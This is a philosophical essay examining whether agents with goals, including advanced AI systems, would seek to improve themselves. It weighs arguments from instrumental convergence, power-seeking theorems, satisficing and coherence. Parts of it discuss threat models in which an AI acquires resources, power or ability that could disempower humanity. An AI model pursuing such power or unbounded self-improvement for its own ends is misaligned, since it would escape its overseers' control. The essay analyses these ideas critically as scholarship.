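Gallow asked his critics which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair challenge, because whether most goals favour improvement changes from row to row. The bottom two rows look more like the goals people actually have, since people rarely care about every detail of how things happen. But these rows give opposite answers, because an agent that wants to get as far as it can will train, while one that wants to finish at a place within easy reach will not. The reader's objection shows that Gallow has not ruled out a tendency towards self-improvement, but it does not show that there is one for most goals.

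### Agents with several goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis in the same way, calling the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about pursuit Goal Pursuit. He made the same distinction in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He quotes three more recent definitions of instrumental convergence, all of which mention only usefulness.

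Gallow's second claim is about what it would be rational for an agent to pursue, whereas Thorstad's is about what agents will do. Thorstad doubts the step from his first claim to his second mainly because agents have several goals. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

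Thorstad is writing about whether AI systems would take power from humanity, and the bank robbery example suits that question better than it suits self-improvement. Robbing a bank and seizing power harm people, but taking a statistics course usually doesn't, so an agent's scruples will seldom stop it from improving itself. It may still prefer to spend the time on its other goals. A lawyer might do better at work if he took an evening course, but he may also want to be home to put his children to bed.

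Having several goals can also make self-improvement more attractive. Learning to read helps with almost everything a person wants to do, so someone with many goals has more reason to learn than someone with one. But improving at a single task serves one goal and takes time from the rest. Thorstad's point is therefore stronger against the prediction that agents will keep improving at each task than against the prediction that they will try to become more able in general.

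Thorstad also asks how far agents would go to get money or power. Most people sometimes pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. To support the fear of a takeover, an argument must show that agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity, not just that they would pursue some.

Self-improvement comes in degrees too. Nearly everyone will look up how to do something, some people train for years, and hardly anyone arranges their whole life around becoming as able as possible. If looking something up counts as trying to become more able, the pursuit claim is easy to defend but predicts very little. An intelligence explosion like the one Good described would require much more than looking things up.

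Thorstad is also sceptical of arguments that count possible goals. His main target is a theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. The values that an agent gives to different outcomes can be swapped around in many ways. Roughly, the theorem shows that in most of the resulting cases the agent does at least as well by keeping its options open.

Thorstad replies that little can be inferred from such a count about how an agent is likely to behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of ways to arrange the values that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

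In another of his examples, an agent can enter "Dreamland", a network of states where it does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem favours going there over staying in the ordinary world. A sensible agent would notice that the states are all much the same and value them similarly, in which case their number no longer matters.

The number line has the same weakness. The chance of training rises from 1/3 to 3/7 only because the second row treats different routes to the same place as one outcome. Real agents get their goals from processes such as evolution, upbringing or design, which do not make every possible goal equally likely. A commuter's reason for driving is a much better guide to whether she will try to become a better driver than the proportion of possible commuters who would want to improve.

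### What it takes to promote a goal

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions an earlier step in the argument. He writes that nearly all philosophers agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Anyone who claims that some act promotes almost every goal first needs an account of what promoting a goal is.

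The obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more probable. It is hard to say what that probability should be compared with, and Sharadin describes three attempts that fail.

One way to judge whether an act is useful is to ask whether it gives the agent a better chance of reaching its goal than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant will be hired if he does nothing and rejected if he follows up on his application. Doing nothing gets him the job, but it can't count as useful here because the test compares doing nothing with itself.

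Another account compares doing an act with not doing it. Suppose the applicant can secure the job by writing to either the head of department or the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Writing to the head guarantees him the job, but on this account it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

The remaining attempt compares the probability of achieving the goal before and after the act. Sharadin imagines an academic who will very probably publish regularly, which would give him a 95% chance of tenure. Publishing occasionally would give him a 75% chance, and publishing nothing almost none. Weighted by how likely he is to do each, his chance at the outset is about 91%. If he decides to publish occasionally, his chance falls to 75%, so this account implies that occasional publishing works against his goal, which Sharadin finds absurd.

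His solution is to make the comparison explicit. An act promotes a goal only relative to another act, if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than the other act would. For example, publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure relative to publishing nothing, but not relative to publishing regularly.

Sharadin applies this to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than none helps with almost any goal, but agents will seldom face that choice. Acquiring extreme amounts rather than moderate ones does not help with every goal. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

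The claim that greater ability is useful is also incomplete, because it doesn't specify what the agent would do instead of improving itself. A programmer who takes an evening class is more likely to finish her project than if she watched television, but she may be less likely to finish it than if she spent the evening working on it. Self-improvement promotes almost any goal better than idleness does. But an agent can usually work on its goal directly, and whether self-improvement would promote the goal more than direct work varies from case to case. Sharadin adds that even when an agent has a reason to improve itself, the reason may be very weak.

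Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. If Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach, each grain she counts brings the world closer to her goal. He argues that having more resources does not bring the world closer to a goal unless resources are part of that goal. By the same reasoning, learning to count faster would not promote Sia's goal, because learning does not change how many grains she has counted.

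This is a poor basis for denying that self-improvement is useful, because it would also imply that most preparation is not useful. Sharpening an axe does not change the tree, but a woodcutter has a reason to do it. As Sharadin notes, defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability. That combination again raises the question of what to compare.

The hardest cases for Sharadin are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, where more resources always seem to help. He replies that Bostrom would have to show such goals are common among superintelligent agents. He also distinguishes having something from pursuing it. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources is harder than trying to acquire moderate amounts and can fail in worse ways.

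That distinction is a weaker argument against self-improvement. An agent can improve in small steps, and a faster method of calculation found this week will speed up every later digit. If an agent expects to go on calculating for a thousand years, some improvement will be worth a week's work unless the agent is very near the limit of its abilities or very bad at learning. It might still have good reason to avoid the largest and riskiest changes to itself.

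## Routine goals and the cost of getting better

Few everyday tasks are like calculating pi for a thousand years. Most adults brush their teeth twice a day for decades without trying to get better at it. The commuter gets to work on time nearly every morning and doesn't spend extra time practising driving. These are routine goals, which an agent reliably achieves well enough and has no interest in achieving better.

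Filing a tax return is another routine goal, and Bostrom counts it as a convergent one. People with very different final goals all file returns, because filing avoids trouble that would get in the way of many other things they want. Yet hardly any of them wants to become a better filer. This is awkward for the claim, because it shows that agents can share an instrumental goal without sharing a wish to improve at it.

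Gallow offers a harder case, in which Sia, his superintelligent agent, wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need a better mind or advanced technology for this, and pursuing them would be irrational because it would delay the milk.

Sia's goal is not routine, because she cares a great deal about how well she does: sooner is always better. She doesn't improve herself because improvement uses up the time she is trying to save. If the errand takes twenty minutes, no improvement can save more than that, and any that takes longer will delay the milk. Ten seconds with a street map might still be worthwhile if it takes a minute off the walk. An upgrade might also be worthwhile for an agent that could upgrade its mind in one second, so the example depends on how quickly Sia can improve as well as on what she wants.

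### When practice pays for itself

A simple rule covers all these cases. An attempt at improvement pays if

*p* × *g* × *n* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the attempt works, *g* is the gain each time the agent uses the improvement, *n* is the number of uses left and *c* is the cost of the attempt. The cost includes whatever else the agent could have done with the time. For the milk errand, *n* is 1. For brushing teeth, *n* is in the tens of thousands but *g* is tiny.

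If *c* is zero, any ability that might ever be useful passes the test, including, in Gallow's example, the ability to dance the Macarena.

Suppose a woman makes coffee every morning, and ten hours of practice would make her 20 seconds faster. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so she would need 1,800 mornings, or almost five years, to save as much time as she spent practicing. If the practice had only a 50% chance of working, it would take 3,600 mornings for the expected saving to equal the practice time.

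The cartoonist Randall Munroe charted how much time is worth spending to make a routine task faster, counting the savings over five years. Explain xkcd's *Is It Worth the Time?*, a page on a fan wiki about his comics, reproduces the figures. Saving 30 seconds on a daily task justifies 12 hours of work, and saving a minute on a weekly task justifies four hours. Saving an hour on a yearly task, such as a tax return, justifies only five hours.

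Readers of the page pointed out that the chart doesn't account for attempts to save time that fail or take longer than expected, or for the maintenance a time-saving system needs. One reader doubted that people keep doing most tasks for more than about two years. Another replied with a list of tasks that do last, including brushing teeth and commuting. For these routines *n* is large, so if improving them isn't worthwhile, *g* must be too small or *c* too large.

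Getting better at a routine task usually brings only a small gain because the largest gains come first. Someone who makes coffee in four minutes can never save more than four minutes, and she probably found the easiest savings in her first few weeks. Most routine goals follow this pattern. Children learn to brush their teeth and new drivers take lessons, but they stop practising once they are good enough. The commuter did once try to become a better driver, which supports the prediction that beginners will try to improve, but it doesn't explain why someone should keep trying after a thousand successful trips.

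### Discounting

One of the wiki's readers objected that time now is worth more than time later, so the chart should discount future savings. Suppose that a second saved tomorrow is worth *d* times as much as a second saved today, where *d* is slightly less than 1. The expected savings are then worth

*p* × *g* × (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ)

However many uses are left, this can never exceed *p* × *g* × *d* / (1 − *d*).

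If the coffee drinker values saved time 10% less for each year she has to wait for it, she needs about seven years instead of five to make up for the ten hours of practice. If she values it 20% less for each year, all her future savings are worth only about nine hours to her today, even if she lives forever, so they never make up for the ten hours she spent.

Bostrom includes a very high discount rate among the reasons why even a superintelligent agent with no rivals might not develop some technology. An agent that discounts at a steady rate and decides against improving now will have the same reason to decide against it later. Next year, the coffee drinker will weigh the effort of practising against the savings that follow exactly as she does now. Bostrom similarly argues that discounting gives an agent that gathers resources no reason to stop at some later date, because it shrinks the value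 of what the agent would put in later as well as what it would get back.

### What a strike taught London's commuters

These sums might suggest that people keep their routines because they have little to gain by changing them. A 48-hour strike on the London Underground in February 2014 let economists test this. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time, so many commuters had to find another way to work. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) uses travel-card records from before and after the strike.

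Larcom and his colleagues studied nearly 7,000 people who had made the same journey on all ten working mornings before the strike. A week after normal service returned, the share making a new journey was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had travelled differently during the strike than among the rest. Other ways of deciding whom the strike had affected gave differences of 1.2 to 2.8 points, but the economists thought the true figure was closer to 5.4. That estimate might be somewhat too high, since people who changed their journey during the strike may have been more willing to change it anyway.

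In a wider sample of regular commuters, those affected cut their travel time by about 1% more than the others did, or roughly 20 seconds on an average journey of 32 minutes. This average saving includes people who went back to their old route, so those who found a faster one presumably saved more.

Spending ten hours searching for a route that saves 20 seconds a trip would not be worthwhile, but trying a new route usually takes only a few extra minutes. Suppose a trial adds ten minutes to a commute and has a 5% chance of revealing a route that is five minutes faster each way. The commuter's expected saving is then 30 seconds a day, which makes up for the ten minutes in 20 working days.

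Larcom and colleagues considered whether the commuters had sensibly stopped looking because searching was costly, or had experimented too little. The economists concluded that search costs were unlikely to explain the behaviour or, in the more cautious wording of the version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, that search costs "alone" were unlikely to explain it. The strike had a stronger effect on people living where the Underground map is more distorted, which suggests that they hadn't realised how close some other stations were.

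In a news release from the University of Cambridge, Larcom said that a small fraction of commuters had found a better route, and that over time their gains outweighed the inconvenience to the many others. These people had a goal that mattered to them and an easy way to achieve it better, but they didn't look for it until the strike forced them to. In terms of the six premises, they failed to recognise that an improvement was available. The study therefore supports the usefulness claim but counts against the pursuit claim, at least for people and their routines. It is also consistent with the idea that most routines leave little to gain, since most of the affected commuters made no lasting change.

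### An improvement that helps with a hundred tasks

The best reply to the everyday counterexamples is that some improvements help with many tasks at once, whereas the calculations so far have counted the gain on only one. If ten hours of training saved the coffee drinker 20 seconds on each of 100 daily tasks, she would save 2,000 seconds a day and recover the training time in 18 days. Over five years, the same daily saving would justify about 1,000 hours of training.

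None of the hundred tasks would on its own justify the training, and she may be content with how she does every one of them. Her coffee-making therefore refutes the claim that every goal produces a wish to get better at achieving it, but not the claim that every agent with many goals has reason to improve in general. Learning to read and learning to plan a day well are both general improvements.

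Even work on a single task can have general benefits. In *XKCD*, a blog post replying to Munroe's chart, Sweigart (2025) complains that the chart omits how working on a task trains a person to be faster next time. Someone who writes a small program to rename her holiday photographs may save little time on that job, but she will write her next program more quickly.

Groups can gain by sharing an improvement. One of the wiki's readers calculated that saving five seconds for each of 15 people at two coffee breaks a day saves about 76 hours over five years. An office manager might reasonably spend a working day finding a faster coffee machine, though each employee would save only about five hours, too little to justify a day's work alone. If the claim is about agents of every kind, it fits the company in this example better than its employees.

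The reply depends on the improvement carrying over from one task to another. Practice at making coffee mostly helps with making coffee. Most adults can already read, count and use a calendar, and there may be no ten-hour course that would speed up a hundred other things they do. Bostrom describes a much clearer case, in which a software agent finds more efficient algorithms and so runs its mental functions faster on the same hardware. That change could speed up all of the agent's thinking.

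The reply also doesn't apply to Sia, who has only one errand, so no other task would benefit from the ten hours. Even an agent with a hundred tasks could use the ten hours in other ways, some of which may help with just as many of its goals.

### When less ability is better

Bostrom expects many agents to want better minds, but he also describes cases where they would have little reason to, such as when they can get reliable expert advice. Someone with a good accountant gains very little by studying tax law, because her return will be correct either way. She still needs to know enough to choose a good accountant.

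Bostrom mentions that acquiring knowledge and intelligence takes time and effort, and that they may require extra storage and processing. If these demands outweigh the benefits, an agent might prefer to know less and be less intelligent. Gallow adds that having more options makes choosing take longer, so an agent may reasonably prefer a short list that someone else has drawn up. It may also prefer to have no more options than its neighbours, because they might resent it for having more.

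After settling on a rock, the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain, an extreme case of giving up an ability that uses more energy than it is worth. In terms of the break-even rule, *n* has fallen almost to zero by then, but the brain still needs energy. The larva doesn't calculate this, because the behavior evolved through natural selection.

An agent may also benefit from ignorance or want it for its own sake. A bank clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe can't give it to a robber, and some people would rather not find out whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease. Bostrom allows for agents that benefit from ignorance because of how others will treat them, and for agents that want to remain ignorant of certain facts.

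He says that all these considerations often apply to human beings. This matters because the default version of the claim can be true despite many exceptions only if they are unusual. But most of the considerations limit which abilities an agent should want, without removing its reason to want any. For example, the client who leaves her taxes to an accountant may still have good reason to learn to drive.

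### Stopping at good enough

Working out whether an improvement is worth making also takes time and effort. Munroe reminds readers in a note to his chart to count the time they spend finding it. The economist Herbert Simon developed a theory of choice for agents that can't do all the calculations standard theory requires.

Economists usually assumed that people could rank every possible outcome and calculate which course of action was best. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon found no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead. For example, a man selling his house may decide to accept any offer of at least $15,000. Offers come one at a time, and he must accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he takes the first that is high enough.

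Simon called this satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he explains that a satisficer forms an idea of how good an option it should find, searches until it finds one that good, and takes it. Other economists had suggested that people search until the cost of looking further equals the expected gain. Simon objected that people would have to estimate those costs and gains in a situation already too complex for them to calculate the best choice.

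Someone can stop searching because an option is good enough or because nothing better is possible, and Simon's examples include both. The man selling his house would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000, though he is satisfied with either. A chess player who finds a way to force checkmate generally plays it without looking for another, which would be no better because either wins the game. Many everyday goals resemble one of these examples. A commuter who arrives on time might still prefer a more pleasant journey, but a man who only wanted to post a letter before the last collection has everything he wanted once he has posted it in time.

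Simon's theory doesn't directly predict whether a satisficer will improve itself. It takes the agent's abilities as given, and Simon treats how to extend them as a separate question from how to act within them. But he does say that when an agent can't find a satisfactory option, it can either look for options it hadn't considered or lower its standard, and that more persistent agents rely more on looking. If roadworks start making the commuter late, for example, she may learn a new route or decide that ten past nine is early enough.

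Standards can also rise. Simon says that people come to expect more when good options are plentiful and less when they are scarce. A satisficer that has become more able, and now meets its old standards easily, may therefore start to want more. Simon also allows that, in the long run, an agent that keeps adjusting its standards might make the same choices as one that searches optimally.

*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, found that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when an agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, but can be highly effective when it doesn't. A defender of the claim might argue that satisficing is a weakness that more capable agents would outgrow. An agent that knows more about its situation may have less need to satisfice, but it has no need to stop wherever it remains uncertain.

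### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Stuart Armstrong argued in his 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to stop satisficing. He imagined an agent that values paperclips and is content once its expected number reaches nine, for example when it is 90% sure that it has made ten. If finding a good plan is difficult but changing the agent's own program is easy, the simplest way for it to reach the target may be to turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser find the plan.

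A commenter illustrated this with a game show. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, will get eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host will offer her nine, and if she refuses those, she will get ten. She knows that she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5 on average. To reach her target, she has to change. If she makes herself a maximiser before the toss, she will refuse the nine and get ten if she wins, which raises her average to nine.

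Another commenter asked why a satisficer would change if it could already reach its target. Armstrong replied that it might not be able to. That is true of Sally, but an agent with a routine goal is by definition already doing well enough. The commuter gets to work on time without becoming a maximiser. Rewriting herself might also meet her standard, but her usual habits already do, so satisficing gives her no reason to prefer either.

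### Thirty-two paperclips

Even a goal that an agent can fully achieve might lead to endless improvement. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximiser whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected utility. It would also keep acquiring resources for the checks. Better instruments and a better mind would presumably make the checks more reliable, so the agent would have a reason to improve itself.

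Bostrom makes this conditional on the agent losing nothing it values by continuing. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and that each check halves the remaining chance. The first check adds 0.5 percentage points to its probability of success, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and the fourth about 0.06. If checks use nothing the agent values, there is always a reason to do another. But if each uses time or materials that the agent values as much as a 0.1-point gain in its probability of success, it will stop after the third. Further checks could add at most 0.125 points in total.

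The argument also requires a maximiser. Armstrong contrasts two agents that people might describe as wanting only a few paperclips. His satisficer would be content with 90% certainty and would not need to count its paperclips again. The other agent gains nothing from paperclips beyond a certain number but still maximises expected utility, so he expects it to count its paperclips obsessively.

Before Sia delivers the milk, self-improvement would only slow her down. Afterwards, if she has no other goal and any doubt that the milk arrived, she too would have a reason to check, and perhaps to become better at checking. Gallow's example works because it concerns what she should do while someone is waiting for the milk.

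The argument that the agent never stops therefore assumes an expected-utility maximiser that is never certain of success and has no better use for its time and resources. Someone who wanted only to maximise her chance of being at her desk by nine would sleep at the office. The commuter goes home because she also wants dinner with her family, and she accepts a small risk of being late the next day.

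## Having a goal without caring how well one pursues it

The agents in the examples so far mostly turned down improvement because it would have taken time or effort. Suppose instead that a free pill with no side effects would make the commuter a slightly better driver. She now arrives on time on 98% of mornings, and the pill would raise that to 99%. She believes all this but doesn't take the pill, because she doesn't care how well she drives.

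Defenders of the claim that an advanced agent with goals must seek to improve itself say that a driver who wants to be on time has a reason to want whatever makes that more likely. Critics think she can want to be on time without taking any interest in her driving. The disagreement depends partly on what it means to have a goal.

### Four accounts of having a goal

In everyday speech, "wanting" something often means having a feeling. A man who longs to see Venice wants to see it even if he never looks up the trains. If a goal is a felt desire, the commuter's attitude isn't contradictory, because she can long for an outcome without longing for everything that would help bring it about. She might still be irrational, but we can't tell from her feelings alone.

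A goal can also be a pattern that lets an observer predict behaviour, as in the definition of a goal-directed agent used so far. Nate Soares uses a similar notion in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), where an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, finds the same approach in Soares's book with Yudkowsky, which treats advanced AI as though it had desires.

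On this account, the commuter can decline the pill and still have the goal. An observer who expected her to take it would be wrong once, but would still be right about what she does when a bridge closes or a tyre goes flat. Soares says that an agent can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so, and the commuter would be a little less goal-oriented than someone who took the pill. She would not be irrational either, because a pattern of behaviour is not a standard that she could fail to meet. People even describe plants this way, although a plant that turns towards the sun makes no attempt to get better at turning. Bau (2026) says that such a plant "wants" to point at the sun, and explains the turning by a chemical gradient and uneven cell growth.

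An expected-utility maximiser has much less freedom. Suppose the commuter's utility function assigns 1 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late, and she values nothing else. The pill raises her expected utility from 0.98 to 0.99. If she knows this, she must take the pill to maximise that function, so she can't be indifferent to it. She could decline it and still be a maximiser if she also valued driving without chemical help more than a one-percentage-point better chance of arriving on time. If she valued only punctuality but were already certain to arrive on time, the pill wouldn't change her expected utility, and she could choose either way.

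Finally, an agent may have a goal in the sense that it has learned routines that usually bring about a result. A commuter leaves at ten past eight, turns left at the church and takes another bridge if the usual one is closed. None of these habits involves looking for better ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how animals rely on such routines. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison without knowing what poison is, because natural selection has given it a sense of taste in which bitterness signals danger. If goals are routines, indifference to improvement is normal, and an agent will try to improve only if one of its routines leads it to, as when children practise walking without anyone explaining why it will be useful.

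A person can fit several of these descriptions at once. But only the utility account rules out indifference to a helpful improvement that has no drawbacks, and it does so by definition.

### Necessary means and helpful ones

An attitude can be irrational without being contradictory. Rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their ends, as the Alaska trip example showed. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known statement of this norm in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), where he held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means within his power, so far as reason guides him.

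A man who intends to drive himself to work legally but has no licence violates the norm if he refuses to take a driving test, but if he already drives adequately, he can skip an advanced course without violating it, because he can get to work without one. Even when improvement is necessary, many philosophers think that giving up the end satisfies the norm just as well as taking the means. For example, someone who learns that a concerto would take her four hours of practice a day may decide not to play it.

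The commuter can get to work without the pill, so she doesn't violate Kant's norm. The same is true of most improvements, which are helpful but not necessary.

She might still violate a stricter norm. It seems irrational to choose an option that is worse than another in some way and better in none. This norm applies to her choice only if she regards a 99% chance of being on time as better than a 98% chance. A maximiser that values punctuality must regard it as better, but someone who merely intends to be at work by nine may have no attitude to the difference.

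This indifference has a limit. If she didn't care whether her chance of being on time was 98% or 10%, it would be hard to believe that she intended to be on time at all. Having a goal therefore seems to involve some interest in being able to achieve it, but the agent may be satisfied with far less ability than it could have.

### Kruel's argument that someone has to make it care

In the LessWrong post *No Basic AI Drives*, Alexander Kruel accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence is useful for almost any goal. But he asks why an artificial agent would use all the intelligence it has, rather than only as much as it is told to use. He regards intelligence as a potential and thinks something else must give the agent an incentive to use it.

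Kruel imagines a human infant without any of its evolved drives, such as those to avoid pain and seek food and status. It would have the same potential as other children but would never try to become rich or rule a country. He also imagines an agent that is told to reach Africa but not how, and so might as well wait for continental drift to take it there. In the discussion under the post, he writes that an artificial agent "simply doesn't care if you don't make it care".

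The infant has no goals, so a claim about agents with goals doesn't apply to it. The traveller is a better example. One commenter supposed that the agent assigned a utility of 100 to being in Africa and had a 0.00001% chance of being destroyed each year. Waiting a year would then lower its expected utility by 0.00001, enough to make a maximiser leave now if nothing else matters to it. Kruel agreed that a full expected-utility maximiser would go, but replied that such an agent is a sophisticated design that nobody is likely to produce by accident.

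With that concession, Kruel and his critics agree about what maximisers do but still disagree about how many capable agents will be maximisers. Another commenter argued that a program like Kruel's patient traveller is certainly possible, but that it behaves exactly like a program that does nothing. People who write software for a purpose would probably include a function that looks for better options.

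Kruel also asks at what level of general intelligence a chess program would begin to improve its play without limit. An ordinary program, like the one whose strength people can turn down, would probably never begin, because it only compares chess moves, and rewriting its own code isn't a chess move. If a programmer adds rewriting to the program's options and has it rank them all by the number of wins expected from each, it will rewrite itself whenever that option ranks first, even though nobody gave it the goal of becoming stronger.

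This is the defenders' main reply to Kruel. The Alignment Forum's entry on instrumental convergence illustrates it with plane passengers, who buy tickets because they want to go somewhere. The entry contrasts this with a deliberately bad argument that passengers must enjoy buying tickets, because nobody can board without one. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares instrumental goals to refuelling, which almost all drivers sometimes need to do, wherever they are going.

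These examples show that an agent doesn't need a separate wish for each means it takes. But a flight requires a ticket and a long drive requires fuel, so a traveller who refused to get them would violate Kant's norm. Self-improvement is usually more like a faster car, and many drivers never buy one because they can make the trip without it.

The reply also assumes an agent that looks for the action that best serves its goal. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* criticises the idea that convergence is a fact about possible plans, independent of how a mind works. It argues that predicting bad outcomes from AI requires a position on how AI will tend to select plans. The same is true of predicting self-improvement. London's commuters had faster routes available for years before the Underground strike, but many weren't looking for them.

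### The idle roommate

In a talk called *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski says the smartest person he ever met was a former roommate who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing the online game World of Warcraft. Cegłowski concludes that people who expect any intelligent agent to want to improve itself are making unwarranted assumptions about motivation. He suggests that an AI might do little except persuade people to bring it brownies.

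The roommate is good evidence that high intelligence doesn't guarantee ambition. He is weaker evidence about agents with goals, because Cegłowski doesn't mention anything the roommate wanted and was failing to get. He may have been improving at what he cared about, since players of World of Warcraft spend much of their time making their characters stronger.

MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) grants that humans aren't maximisers and that designers may manage to build AI systems with similarly limited aims. But it says such systems will probably be the exception, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". Game theory, economics and AI all use mathematical descriptions of agents that try to maximise something. Companies also have a clear reason to want systems that solve more problems more quickly, and no similar reason to build one that only plays World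 of Warcraft.

This reply is about what people will choose to build, and it does not refute Cegłowski's point about intelligence. An agent can also be easy to specify but hard to build. The formula for expected utility fits on one line, but no real agent can work through every action and outcome.

Heylighen takes this difficulty much further, arguing that the variables in a realistic decision interact in so many ways that no physical computer could evaluate all the possibilities, and that this rules out the convergence of instrumental values. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A householder who wants a warm, dry and affordable home has this kind of goal and doesn't need to maximise anything.

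The limits of computation don't rule out self-improvement, though. A student doesn't have to consider every possible plan for her life to see that a dictionary will help her read French. Similarly, an agent with only rough estimates and a few options can notice a useful improvement, and may sometimes choose it.

### Routines instead of maximising

A related criticism is that agents carry out routines rather than maximise. These routines achieve goals in the conditions in which the agent acquired them, and observers summarise the result by saying that the agent is trying to achieve something. On this view, an agent doesn't search for every useful means just because it has a goal. It would need separate routines for self-improvement, which someone would have to design or some process would have to produce.

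A commenter on Kruel's post made the point with a simple programming task. A programmer can't just tell a computer to find the largest value of a function *f*(*x*). The program also needs a method, such as trying 1,000 random values of *x* and keeping the best. A better method might be to keep the ten best values so far and try more numbers close to them. Programs using these two methods have the same goal, but neither will invent a third method, because neither contains code for doing so.

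Humans provide a different kind of evidence. Early humans pursued good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends, which at the time went together with having many descendants. Soares writes that aliens watching them might have thought they were trying to spread their genes as widely as possible, but humans later invented birth control.

The argument shows that an agent's goal isn't enough to predict that it will improve itself. The agent still might, because routines can be very general. Someone who habitually asks whether there is an easier way will find improvements in many areas of life, and her behaviour may be hard to tell apart from a maximiser's. One has to know how an agent got its routines to tell which kind it is.

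The engineer Eric Drexler makes this the centre of his argument about AI in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), which contrasts biological evolution with machine learning. Evolution selects whole organisms, and those that fail to maintain themselves leave no descendants, so everything about an animal's mind exists because it helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. In machine learning, developers select the internal settings, designs and training methods that perform well on tasks, without regard to whether a particular system continues to exist. He expects this to produce what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one.

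Drexler points out that Bostrom's thesis is about systems that act on final goals, so it doesn't cover a system that can only reason about goals. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Boudry similarly thinks it unfortunate that people use "goal" for both the lasting drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of programs.

Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. He now lists self-modification among the things that are necessary for organisms, which have to grow, heal and learn, but optional for AI, which people can update from outside. He says the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, but argues that capable AI systems need not be the kind of agent to which those arguments apply. The essay therefore doesn't provide an example of an agent that has a goal and is indifferent to its own ability.

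### Do long tasks require wanting?

Soares thinks this separation between ability and wanting no longer holds when tasks are long and difficult. Someone carrying out a large engineering project will meet many unforeseen problems. If she changed targets each time, she would rarely finish anything. To succeed, she has to keep returning to the same target and find a way round each obstacle. Soares takes wanting something to mean behaving like this, so he regards the connection between wanting and being able to do such tasks as almost a tautology.

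If he is right, some self-improvement follows, because an agent that is good at removing obstacles will sometimes find that the obstacle is its own lack of skill, and will then have to learn. But this applies only to improvement the agent needs to finish its task. The commuter who arrives on time 98% of the time isn't stuck, so she could be very persistent and still not take the pill.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that Soares was using "want" in more than one sense. A system may be good at working out which action would produce the most of some outcome X without wanting X, and it may do equally well if asked about Y. Similarly, a travel agent can plan one customer's trip to Rome and another's to Oslo without wanting to visit either city. Christiano accepted that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares had overstated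 the link between wanting things and doing long tasks.

Another commenter suggested that an organisation can achieve long-term goals even if none of its parts has long-term goals. For example, an AI could work on a six-month project while a person rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. The AI might then care only about the next rating. The commenter thought companies often work this way, but conceded that it might be inefficient.

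This matters for self-improvement because the argument's first premise requires a long-term goal. An employee who only wants to satisfy her manager this week has little reason to spend it learning something that will be useful next year, but the company may have a reason to send her on a course. Soares could reply that the company then has the long-term goal, and that the company is the agent to watch.

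### Pressure towards coherence

Some defenders argue that even an agent that starts out indifferent or confused will tend to become more like a maximiser. Omohundro gave a version of this argument in Memphis. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep driving from city to city, using up time and energy without becoming better off by its own standards. Other agents can take its money by offering it a series of trades, each of which it likes. He said that, by a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such exploitation only if it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. He expected a system that could examine itself to remove its own irrationalities, if doing so didn't take too many resources.

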